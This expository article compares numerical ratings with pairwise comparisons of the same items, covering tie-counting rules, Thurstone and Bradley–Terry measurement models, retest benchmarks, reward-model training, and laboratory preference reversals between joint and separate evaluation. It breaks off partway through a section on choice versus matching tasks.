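# Ratings and later pairwise comparisons of the same items: whether they agree, and whether rating first biases the comparison

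## What ratings and pairwise comparisons are, and what it means for them to agree

People who want to measure how good something is, such as a wine, a student essay or a chatbot's answer, usually ask for one of two kinds of judgment. A rating is a score for one item on a fixed numerical scale, such as 1 to 7. A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two items is better, sometimes with the option of a tie. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) traces the analysis of comparisons back to 1927, and the Likert scale, the best-known rating format, dates from 1932. If ratings and comparisons measure the same thing, they should put the same items in the same order. Researchers have asked whether they do, and whether rating items first changes how a person then compares them.

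Suppose a reader, Ana, has three written answers about how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. She scores them one at a time from 1 to 7, giving A a 6, B a 6 and C a 4. Then she sees them two at a time and picks A over B, A over C, and B over C.

Each task leaves out part of Ana's opinion. If she thought all three answers were poor, her ratings would drop to something like 3, 3 and 1, but her comparisons would be the same. Her ratings don't show that she prefers A to B, because the difference was too small to be worth a whole point.

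Comparing items also usually takes more work than rating them. Rating *n* items takes *n* ratings, but comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for 10 items and 1,225 for 50. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both ways. They collected only half of the possible pairs, but the experts still spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk argue that comparing is simpler and can be faster, which may hold for a single judgment or a well-chosen set of pairs. The choice of pairs matters because, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out, a comparison may turn out to be between the two worst items, which is little help to someone looking for the best.

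### From scores to an order

Checking Ana's ratings against her comparisons requires turning the ratings into an order, called the rating-implied order. In each pair, the item with the higher rating comes first, and equal ratings make a tie. Ana's ratings put A and B above C and tie A with B. This order matches her comparisons on the two pairs that include C, but for A and B, she rated the items equally and then picked a winner in the comparison. A strict reversal is a pair on which the ratings favour one item and the comparison favours the other. Ana has none, but she would have had one if she had picked C over B after rating them 4 and 6.

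Ties are common in ratings because a seven-point scale has only seven values, and people do not use them evenly. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected 1-to-7 ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same answers from a language model. About 80% of the answers were rated above 4, so many had the same rating, and 40.8% of the pairs that people judged were tied on ratings.

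How often comparisons end in a tie depends on the options people are given. Bansal and colleagues let people choose "equal", and people did so for 30.9% of pairs. *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), an experiment on ways of judging paintings, allowed no ties. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbot answers, offered five choices, ranging from one answer being much better to the other being much better, with "about the same" in the middle. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forcing a choice. In their simulations, allowing "no preference" and counting it as half a vote for each item gave steadier estimates but made the differences between items look smaller than they were.

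### Counting the ties

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the order implied by the ratings matches the comparison. It can change a lot depending on how we count one-sided ties, which are pairs where one task gives a tie and the other a winner. Ana has one such pair, and her other two pairs match. Her agreement rate is 67% if the one-sided tie counts as a disagreement, 83% if it counts as half an agreement, and 100% if we drop every pair with a tie in it.

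The table gives the general rules and applies them to Ana's pairs and to the 500 pairs that people judged for Bansal and colleagues. M is the number of pairs with the same winner in both tasks, R is the number of strict reversals, S is the number of one-sided ties, and B is the number of pairs tied in both tasks. The last two figures in the right-hand column are calculated from the paper's counts.

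| Treatment of ties | Agreement rate | Ana | Bansal and colleagues, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided ties count as disagreement | (M + B) / (M + R + S + B) | 67% | 40.6% |
| One-sided ties count as half agreement | (M + B + S/2) / (M + R + S + B) | 83% | 63% |
| Pairs with any tie drop out | M / (M + R) | 100% | 66% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs, which is correct under the first rule. Strict reversals make up 14.2% of the pairs, and one-sided ties make up another 45%. A reader who saw only the 60% figure could easily think that people contradicted themselves on most pairs.

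Counting each one-sided tie as half agreement gives the match rate one would expect on average if a coin toss settled those ties. Bansal and colleagues use this rule elsewhere in the same paper, where they check one person's comparisons against the majority of three other people's and find 62.7% agreement. Under the same rule, ratings and comparisons agree at nearly the same rate, about 63%. The 40.6% figure doesn't include half credit, so setting it beside 62.7% makes people look far more consistent with one another than ratings are with comparisons.

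The first rule is even harsher when judges must pick a winner, because every pair with equal ratings then counts as a disagreement. If 40% of pairs have equal ratings, even a perfectly consistent judge cannot exceed 60% agreement.

A version of Kendall's distance can express several of these rules as settings of one number, *p*. Kendall's distance, a standard measure of how far apart two orders are, adds 1 for every pair that the orders rank in opposite ways. The version that *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) uses also adds *p* for every pair tied in one order but not in the other, and nothing for a pair tied in both. *Kendall Tau Sequence Distance* (2019) credits this version to Ronald Fagin and colleagues. Setting *p* = 1 treats a one-sided tie as a full disagreement, and *p* = ½ treats it as half a disagreement. Setting *p* = 0 is more lenient than dropping the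 one-sided ties, because they stay in the total and count as agreement.

The value of *p* should be at least ½. The orders "A above B" and "B above A" are a distance of 1 apart. Going from one to the other through "A level with B" gives a total of 2*p*, which should not be less than the direct distance. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) gives a more practical reason for keeping *p* above zero, which is that an order with everything level would otherwise show no disagreement with any order. A rater who gave every answer a 5 would then appear perfectly consistent. Dropping ties does not solve this, because such a rater leaves no pairs to count.

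The rule for counting ties can change which of two judges looks better. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example from machine translation, where researchers check automatic scores against human ones. Six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One automatic metric gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If a tie in only one of the two sets of scores counts as disagreement, the first metric agrees with the human scores on 14 of the 15 pairs (93%) and the second on 9 (60%). If tied pairs are dropped, the second metric agrees on all nine remaining pairs and the first on eight. Reports of an agreement rate should therefore also give the share of strict reversals.

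### Why the two orders can differ

Suppose Ana picks C over B, against her own ratings. One possible cause is random error. She may have been tired or skimmed, and would answer differently if asked again. Retest agreement, which is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again, shows how large this error is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in which they had originally chosen a winner. They chose the same winner in 68% of them, with a rate of 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. That is a small sample, and the experts in Zhao and colleagues' study were more consistent. They could choose either painting or a tie, and they gave the same answer on 78% to 93% of repeated pairs. But a pair could be repeated after as few as ten others, so they may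 have remembered their earlier answers.

A coarse scale can also hide a difference that the person can see, as with Ana's two 6s. In an experiment in *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), people rated sensations on the skin and then compared only those whose ratings were less than two points apart. The paper suggests that the comparisons gave clear judgments where the ratings were ambiguous. This design is useful for getting a finer order, but it leaves out the pairs on which the two methods would most likely have agreed, so an agreement rate computed from it would be low.

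People may use the same scale differently, so comparing one person's rating with another's can put items in the wrong order. If a stricter reader, Ben, rates the three answers 4, 3 and 2, he and Ana both put B above C, but Ben's 3 for B is lower than Ana's 4 for C. For this reason, *Ratings are Overrated!* (2015), a review that argues strongly for comparisons, advises using ratings to rank items only when the ratings come from the same person. Even experts can differ widely. The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study scored paintings from 1 to 5 using reference paintings for each level, yet their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that one person's scale can also shift from one day to the next.

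Different attributes may matter in each task. Ana might score an answer mainly on whether it is correct, then choose between two answers by which one reads better. This would be a response-mode effect, a systematic change in the order of items, beyond random error, caused by the form of the question. Bansal and colleagues suspect a similar effect, though their evidence is weak. They say in their abstract that people rate dense answers higher but favour accuracy when they compare. But in one case they describe in detail, the denser answer was preferred in the comparison and rated lower for being dense.

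Shifting attributes can also produce a circle, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Ratings can't form a circle because numbers have a fixed order, so at least one of the three comparisons must disagree with the ratings. Circles were rare among the painting experts, making up between 0.1% and 4.5% of triples.

Carry-over is the effect of an earlier answer, such as a rating, on a later answer about the same items. It can cause or reduce mismatch.

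### Matching orders and an altered second task

We can check whether the orders match using ratings and comparisons of the same items. To test for carry-over, meaning that rating first changes the comparison, we also need comparisons from people who have not rated anything, and people should be assigned to the two groups at random.

Suppose everyone in a study rates the answers first, and 90% then pick B over C, in line with their ratings. They may have a stable preference that both tasks measure, or they may remember giving B the higher score and pick it to avoid contradicting themselves. Collecting more data in the same way would not show which explanation is right. If only 75% of a second group that never rated the answers pick B, the rating task made a difference. That difference might not come from an effort to stay consistent, because the first group also read each answer separately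 before comparing them. A third group that read the answers separately without scoring them would show how much of the difference comes from the extra reading.

Zhao and colleagues had all their experts rate the paintings first and compare them after a two-day rest, to keep remembered scores from influencing the comparisons. They concede that some familiarity with the paintings may have remained. Since every expert worked in the same order, there is no way to tell from the data how well the rest worked. A longer break gives people more time to forget their scores, but also more time for their standards to drift, which adds mismatch of its own. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, each crowd worker used star ratings, free numerical scores and pairwise comparisons, in a design that let the researchers analyse the bias from the order of the methods. Testing whether rating first biases the comparison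 requires experiments that vary the order of the tasks or leave one out.

### Preferences as training data

Developers of AI systems collect human preferences on a large scale, mostly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which learns from human or machine judgments to predict how good an AI system's output is. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

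A reward model can be trained on either ratings or comparisons. Bansal and colleagues trained one model to reproduce ratings and another to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. From Ana's judgments, the first model would learn to score A and B equally, and the second would learn to score A higher. The researchers discarded every pair marked "equal" because the second model's training required a preferred answer in each pair.

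Developers and researchers can also use a language model, called a judge model, to rate or compare outputs in place of a person. Bansal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, paying $150 for 24,600 ratings and $600 for 46,500 comparisons. They showed it each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time, and recorded a tie if it chose a different answer the second time.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) spells out an assumption behind most of this training, that for any two answers there is a fixed probability that people prefer one to the other, and that disagreement between raters is noise around it. Measurement models express the same idea by assuming that each item has a latent quality, an unobserved value that underlies both ratings and comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models on comparisons, the chance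 that one item beats another depends only on the difference between their latent qualities, and not on what the person did beforehand or the form of the question.

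## What measurement models predict when nothing but error separates the two tasks

Suppose Ana has one stable opinion of each answer, and both her ratings and her comparisons reflect it with some random error. Her ratings and comparisons will still disagree on some pairs. Measurement models predict how many, which gives a baseline for judging the disagreement that studies find.

### Models for comparisons

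In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone started from the fact that a person who compares the same two things twice does not always give the same answer. He concluded that the impression a thing makes varies from one occasion to the next. A sample of handwriting, for example, makes a typical impression, its latent quality, but it may seem a little better or worse at a given moment. Someone who compares two samples picks the one that makes the better impression at the time.

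In the simplest version of the model, which Thurstone called Case V, the errors follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), have the same spread for every item, and are independent of one another. The chance that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / (*c*√2))

Here *a* and *b* are the latent qualities of A and B, and *c* is the standard deviation of the error in the impression of one item. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The √2 is there because both impressions vary, so their difference varies more than either one.

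Thurstone's full law allows the two items to have different errors, *c*₁ and *c*₂, and replaces *c*√2 with √(*c*₁² + *c*₂² − 2*rc*₁*c*₂), where *r* is the correlation between the two errors within one judgment. Someone in a generous mood may see both samples as better than usual, which makes *r* positive, and the shared part of the error cancels out. A very fine sample can also make the one beside it look worse, which makes *r* negative. Thurstone thought this contrast was slight for complex things such as handwriting and set *r* to zero for them.

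The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength, *u* for A and *v* for B:

P(A beats B) = *u* / (*u* + *v*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

In the second form, the latent qualities *a* and *b* are the logarithms of the strengths. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. One way to derive the model is to require that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

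The choice between the two models rarely matters. If we scale them so that both give A a 69% chance of being chosen over B, doubling the gap in quality raises that chance to 84% in both, and tripling it raises it to 94% in Thurstone's model and 92% in Bradley–Terry.

Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies his model to a taste test of four versions of a product. Tasters preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, and the fitted model predicts 116. Tasters never compared versions 3 and 4 with each other, but they compared both with versions 1 and 2, so the model can predict that version 3 would win 62% of the time. Bradley writes that the model usually fits food and consumer tests well. When it doesn't, it is often because one item has a characteristic the others lack, so a single number per item can't describe people's choices.

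### A model for ratings

A threshold model describes ratings in a similar way. The rater forms an impression of one item, equal to its latent quality plus an error, and the scale cuts the range of possible impressions into categories. A seven-point scale has six cuts, *t*₁ to *t*₆. The rater gives a 4 if the impression falls between *t*₃ and *t*₄, and in general

P(rating of A is *k*) = Φ((*t*ₖ − *a*) / *s*) − Φ((*t*ₖ₋₁ − *a*) / *s*)

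where *s* is the standard deviation of the rating error. There is no lower cut for a rating of 1 and no upper cut for a 7, so we set *t*₀ to minus infinity and *t*₇ to plus infinity. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is a scale with a single cut. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* treats both tasks this way, as coarse readings of the same latent quality, and models that do so can be fitted to both kinds of data at once.

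### How often two error-prone answers agree

Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 points on the rating scale, and the error has a standard deviation of 1 per item in ratings and 0.7 per item in comparisons. If the rater could give unrounded scores, A would score higher with probability Φ(0.5 / 1.41), or 64%. A would win the comparison with probability Φ(0.5 / 0.99), or 69%.

Correlated errors could produce the smaller comparison error without any change in how people judge. If each impression still has an error of 1 when the items are side by side, but the two errors correlate at 0.51, Thurstone's full law gives the same 69%.

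The two tasks agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance of agreement is 0.64 × 0.69 + 0.36 × 0.31, or about 55%. That is only slightly above the 50% expected from choosing at random, even though the person has one fixed opinion and there is no response-mode effect.

Now suppose the rater uses whole points, with A's quality at 4.25, B's at 3.75, and the cuts at 1.5, 2.5 and so on up to 6.5. A gets the higher rating 50% of the time, B gets it 24% of the time, and they tie 26% of the time. If the comparison allows no ties, agreement is 42% when we count tied ratings as disagreement, 55% when we count them as half agreement, and 57% when we drop them. In 32% of all cases, the comparison favours the item with the lower rating.

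Rounding loses more information when the rater is precise. With a rating error of only 0.1, both items would get a 4 about 99% of the time, and adding equally precise raters would hardly help tell them apart. If the qualities were 4.75 and 4.25 instead, the same rater would give a 5 and a 4 almost every time. A larger error spreads the ratings over several points, so an average over many raters can show a difference smaller than one point.

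Averaging ten people's ratings reduces the error to about a third of one person's. The table shows the effect, assuming that each item has the same latent quality for all ten people and that their errors are independent. Ties in either task count as half, and the comparison result for ten people is their majority vote.

| Case | Ratings give the right order | Comparisons give the right order | The two agree |
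|---|---|---|---|
| One person, gap of 0.5, unrounded ratings | 64% | 69% | 55% |
| One person, gap of 0.5, whole points | 63% | 69% | 55% |
| Ten people, gap of 0.5, whole points | 86% | 89% | 78% |
| One person, gap of 2, unrounded ratings | 92% | 98% | 90% |

An agreement rate depends heavily on which pairs a study uses and how many people judge each pair. Two studies with the same people and the same scale could report 55% and 90% agreement only because the first used pairs whose items were closer together.

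### The retest benchmark

Researchers don't know the true gaps or the size of the errors, but they can ask people the same question twice. Call an answer right if it matches the person's own latent order, and let *g* be the chance of a right answer. If errors are independent, two answers to the same question match with probability

retest agreement = *g*² + (1 − *g*)²

The ten people in the study of personalised chatbot answers chose the same winner in 68% of repeated comparisons. If that is the retest agreement for a choice between two items, *g* is 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A comparison and the order implied by ratings also match when both are right or both are wrong, so if ratings are equally reliable, the two should agree on 68% of pairs. An observed agreement of 68% would then be as high as error allows, even though nearly a third of pairs conflict.

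The two methods may not be equally reliable. If *T*₁ and *T*₂ are their retest agreements, the benchmark becomes

expected agreement = ½ + ½√((2*T*₁ − 1)(2*T*₂ − 1))

If repeated comparisons agree 68% of the time and repeated ratings give the same order 60% of the time, the expected agreement between ratings and comparisons is 63%. Measuring *T*₂ means having people rate both items again and checking whether the order is the same. Tied ratings need to be handled the same way throughout, most simply by settling each tie with a coin toss.

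The 80% accuracy figure holds only if every pair is equally hard. If a person guessed on half the pairs and was right 92% of the time on the rest, retest agreement would still be about 68%, but average accuracy would be only 71%. The benchmark for agreement between the two methods stays at 68% however much the pairs differ in difficulty, as long as the methods are equally accurate on each pair. If the methods do well on different pairs, agreement falls below the formula's figure.

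The errors must also be symmetric, meaning that people are equally likely to make a mistake whichever item is better. Someone who always picks the item on the left has a retest agreement of 100% if the items stay in place, and about 50% if they switch sides at random. Remembering and repeating the first answer also raises retest agreement, which sets the benchmark too high and can make ordinary error look like a response-mode effect. The gap between the two tests should be about as long as the gap between the rating and the comparison, so that people have equal time to forget their answers or change their standards.

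If one group rates the items and another compares them, differences in taste add to the disagreement. Agreement between different people doing the same task is then a fairer benchmark than one person's retest agreement, which sets the standard too high.

### Personal scales and what comparisons lose

The calculations so far use one set of cuts for everyone. Real raters place their cuts differently, so one person's 2 may be another's 4. In *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, Wang and Shah (2018) give each rater an unknown function that turns an item's true value into a score. They assume only that the function always gives better items higher scores. This covers strict raters such as Ben and people who stretch the scale unevenly, so that one person's 0.2 and 0.3 correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9.

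Subtracting each rater's average corrects for leniency, but not for uneven stretching of the scale. It also requires enough ratings from each rater to estimate the average well. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who found that adjusting reviewers' scores was generally "significantly harmful".

In the worked example, suppose the raters also differ in leniency, with a standard deviation of one point. If different people rate A and B, the chance of the right order falls from 64% to 60%. If the same person rates both, that person's leniency cancels out and the chance stays at 64%, apart from the effects of rounding. A person's rating habits can still change between sessions. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk describe an image-quality dataset with ratings collected in seven sessions, one for each type of distortion. Putting the sessions on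 one scale required further experiments in which people rated some of the images again.

Comparisons avoid the problem because the person doesn't have to turn an impression into a number. A strict judge and a lenient one will both pick A if they find A better than B, wherever they place their cuts between ratings.

Pairwise comparisons don't measure the absolute level of either item, and a single comparison has the same result whether A is slightly better or far better. Repeated comparisons reveal the gap only relative to the error, so A wins 69% of the time whether the gap is 0.5 with an error of 0.7 or 1 with an error of 1.4. If A wins 27 of 30 comparisons, Thurstone's formula gives a finite gap, but if A wins all 30, the estimate is infinite. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk therefore recommend comparing items close enough for people to disagree about, and they adjust the estimates to keep distances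 from growing too large.

Ana's comparisons can't show how good the answers are in absolute terms, however many she makes, because she would make the same choices if all three answers were poor. Deciding whether any of them is good enough to publish requires a rating or some other fixed standard.

Wang and Shah prove that ratings can hold useful information beyond their order even when reviewers use personal scales and each scores only one item. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better of two papers 0.9 and the worse 0.7, a strict one would give them 0.3 and 0.2, and each reviewer is randomly assigned one paper. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.2, so the order is right and the gap is 0.7. If the strict reviewer gets the better paper, it scores 0.3 and the other scores 0.7, so the order is wrong and the gap is 0.4. Always choosing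 the paper with the higher score is therefore right half the time. But the higher score is more likely to belong to the better paper when the gap is wide, so Wang and Shah propose choosing that paper with a probability that grows with the gap. One version of this rule picks the better paper 53% of the time in this example.

The gain is small, but their proof guarantees some gain for any two reviewers of this kind. They exclude quick crowdsourced tasks from their claim because people's scores in those tasks may not match how they would rank the items directly.

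### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested whether comparisons contain less error than ratings. The researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, who were randomly assigned to give ratings or compare pairs. The researchers turned the ratings into an order by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

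Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give revised results:

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% |
| People's ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
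| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% |

The first five tasks have correct answers. For the last two, which don't, "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another. Comparing had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, but the difference was large only for circles and piano notes. If all the pairs in a task had the same gap, the scoring error would be about 1.6 times the comparison error for circles, 1.5 times for notes and 1.1 times for city distances. The worked example above uses a ratio of 1.4.

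Workers finished the comparison version in 44% to 73% of the time the scoring version took. These times are for a whole task, and showing the questions in pairs can reduce the number of answers, so they don't prove that a single comparison is quicker than a single score.

If people compared two items by scoring each in their heads and subtracting, their comparisons should have been no more accurate than their scores. They were more accurate, so Shah and colleagues argue that people compare in some other way. The results count against the simplest version of scoring and subtracting, in which both tasks have the same independent errors. But errors shared between two items seen together could also make comparisons more accurate, with no change in what people value. Each worker did only one of the two tasks, so the experiment can't show whether any individual's scores and choices conflicted.

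Scores can be the better method even when comparisons have less error per answer, because a score also carries information about size. When *n* answers are spread evenly over *d* items, and *n* is large enough, the expected squared error in the estimated qualities changes with *n* and *d* in the same way for both methods. The better choice therefore depends only on how large the errors are and how widely the qualities range, not on the number of items or answers. This mathematical result assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that the models are roughly correct.

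The results give no usable threshold, however. In the 2014 paper, they guarantee an advantage for comparing only if the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the scoring error is at least 80 times that of the comparison error, and the required ratio is often far higher. They guarantee an advantage for scoring only at the opposite extreme. Most real tasks probably fall in between. The paper recommends trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the error in each.

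The researchers also estimated the true values by combining the answers of five workers at a time. Scoring gave a slightly smaller squared error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), where the two error rates were close. Comparing gave a smaller error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Comparing also ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random order. For city distances, tau was 0.547 for comparing and 0.085 for scoring.

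The last figure, 0.085, needs caution because both papers report it, even though the 2014 paper gives a 46% error for scoring distances and the 2015 paper gives 20%. An error of 20% on individual pairs should normally produce a much better order than 0.085 indicates.

### What would show a real response-mode effect

Strict reversals alone are weak evidence that anything but error separates the two tasks, since error produced them on 32% of occasions in the rounded example. Error can also make reversals more common in one direction than the other. With unrounded ratings in the same example, the ratings favour B and the comparison favours A 25% of the time, while the opposite happens 20% of the time. The only reason for the difference is that the comparisons are more accurate.

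Opposite majorities are much stronger evidence. Suppose 100 people rate A and B, and 65 of them give A the higher score, but 65 of another 100 choose B in a comparison. If everyone shares one latent order, people should favour the better item more than half the time in each task, so at least one majority must have favoured the worse item by chance. The chance of 65 or more out of 100 people doing so is at most 0.2%. A search through a thousand pairs could still turn up a few such results, so it is safer to choose the pairs in advance or repeat the experiment with new people.

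Adding people also helps to separate the two explanations, because averaging shrinks random error but not an effect that pushes everyone the same way. If random error were the only difference between the tasks, then with 100 people per task, mean ratings and majority choices would almost always put the worked example's pair in the same order.

Differences in taste can look like a response-mode effect when a study compares average ratings with majority votes. If six people rate A 5 and B 4, and four people rate A 2 and B 6, B has the higher average (4.8 against 3.8), yet A wins the vote by six to four, even though everyone votes for the item they rated higher. Counting how many people rate each item higher, instead of averaging, removes most of the problem. Having the same people do both tasks more than once is an even better test, because it shows whether individuals order the items differently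 in the two tasks.

The retest benchmark provides a second kind of evidence, which doesn't require the effect to favour the same item for everyone. If both methods have a retest agreement of 68% but agree with each other on only 55% of pairs, independent error does not explain the 13-point gap. This test needs retest figures for both methods. If ratings had a retest agreement of 53% and comparisons stayed at 68%, the benchmark would fall to 57%, and error could account for almost all of the disagreement.

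## Laboratory experiments in which judging one item and choosing between two give opposite orders

In some laboratory experiments, the majority favoured one item when rating and the other when choosing, which random error can't easily explain. In 1992, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White asked people to imagine a dispute with a neighbour over money from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800. Another gave each side $500. When people compared these two settlements side by side, 75% said the first was more acceptable. When people rated the acceptability of settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher.

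If both percentages hold for the same population, at least 46% of people would show a strict reversal on this pair, because groups of 75% and 71% must overlap by at least that much. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls this study the original demonstration of a reversal between joint evaluation, where people see the options together, and separate evaluation, where they see them one at a time.

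When people move from ratings to pairwise comparisons, they see both items instead of one and give a different kind of answer. Hsee and colleagues credit Goldstein and Einhorn (1987) with distinguishing these two changes. The neighbour experiment made both changes at once, so it can't show which one mattered. Other experiments made only one of them, and their results suggest that either can be enough to reverse an order.

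### Seeing one item or two

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, kept the question the same and changed only what people saw. He asked 116 students to imagine that they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a music dictionary in a used book store. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover, but was otherwise like new. One group saw both dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each. Two other groups each saw a single dictionary, which they believed was the only one in the store, and said how much they would pay for it.

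Students who saw both dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Among those who saw only one, the like-new dictionary got higher offers on average.

Some made-up prices show how this can happen. Suppose a student would pay $20 for a typical used dictionary, $3 more for one in like-new condition, and $4 less for one with a torn cover.

- A student who sees only the smaller dictionary doesn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, so the number adds nothing to the price. The student offers $23 because the book is like new.
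- A student who sees only the larger dictionary doesn't know whether 20,000 entries is a lot either, and offers $16 because of the torn cover.
- A student who sees both can tell that one has twice as many entries as the other. If that adds $6 to the larger dictionary and takes $6 off the smaller one, the offers become $22 and $17.

The condition of the books makes a difference of $7 whether students see one book or both. The number of entries makes no difference when they see one book and a difference of $12 when they see both. Hsee explains this with the evaluability hypothesis, which predicts that an item that is better on something hard to judge alone will gain when people judge the items side by side instead of separately.

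Whether something is hard to judge depends on what the person already knows. Hsee and colleagues asked 294 students to rate a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college from 0 to 10. Each student saw one applicant with one test score. Students who knew only that higher scores were better gave average ratings of 5.13 to a score of 1,100 and 5.84 to a score of 1,400. Students who knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best gave average ratings of 3.04 and 8.30. A third group knew only that the average score was 1,250. They rated 1,100 and 1,200 about the same, and 1,300 and 1,400 about the same, but rated the upper two clearly higher than the lower two.

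If this explanation is right, giving people the missing knowledge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD changers. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students learned that lower distortion meant better sound. Half of them also learned that distortion in most machines on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%.

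| What students knew about distortion | How they saw the machines | Offer for better sound | Offer for more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower is better | Side by side | $228 | $204 |
| Lower is better | One only | $212 | $256 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | Side by side | $222 | $186 |
| Lower is better, and the usual range | One only | $222 | $177 |

The reversal disappeared when students knew the range. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the only change was one added sentence; the machines and the question stayed the same. In an experiment with televisions, added information produced a reversal instead. There was no reversal when students saw two unexplained scores, one for picture clarity and one for the warranty, but one appeared when Hsee told them that the warranty score was a number of months.

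The statistical evidence is stronger for a shift in relative value than for two opposite orders. The next table gives p-values. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Items | People | Favoured side by side | Favoured alone | Shift between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
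| Dictionaries | 116 | More entries (p < 0.001) | Like new (p = 0.10) | p < 0.001 |
| Job candidates | 112 | More experience (p = 0.10) | Higher grades (p < 0.001) | p < 0.001 |
| Televisions, warranty explained | 98 | Clearer picture (p < 0.001) | Longer warranty (p = 0.12) | p < 0.01 |
| CD changers, range unknown | 202, including those told the range | Better sound (p = 0.06) | More discs (p < 0.01) | p < 0.01 |

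In each of the four experiments, one of the two orders falls short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though not always the same one. Any single result could therefore be a large shift rather than a true reversal. But all four went in the direction the hypothesis predicts, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the orders did not really change.

Hsee (1998) found reversals even when one item was plainly better. People who saw only one set of dinnerware would pay more for it if it had 24 intact pieces than if it had those 24 plus 7 more intact pieces and 9 broken ones. People who saw both sets would pay more for the larger one. A set with broken pieces looks bad by itself, and few students know whether 31 intact pieces is a lot. Vonasch, Hung and colleagues repeated Hsee's experiments in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations* (2023) and describe the replication as mostly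 successful.

People who see only one item may also judge it against others of its kind. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade asked people about multiple myeloma (a cancer) among the elderly and cyanide fishing in coral reefs. People judged the fishing problem more important when they saw each problem alone, but the cancer more important when they saw both. Hsee and colleagues suggest that the cancer seemed minor among human health problems, while cyanide fishing seemed serious among ecological ones. On this account, comparison helps an item that ranks low within an important category.

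The neighbour experiment has another possible explanation. In 1998, Bazerman and two other colleagues proposed that people judging one option follow what they want, which is to avoid unfair treatment, while people comparing options give more weight to what they think they should consider, which is the money. Comparison should then favour the option people think they ought to prefer. Hsee and colleagues accept that this could be true of disputes about fairness. But it is hard to say whether grades or experience is the "want" in a hiring decision, and the proposal does not explain why information about distortion removed the reversal for CD changers.

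### Changing the question when both items are in view

Reversals can also occur when people see both items throughout. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 2012, a reprint of work from 1988) compared choice with a matching task. One problem involved two candidates for a production engineer job. Candidate A scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and candidate B scored 78 and 91. Most people who chose between them picked A.

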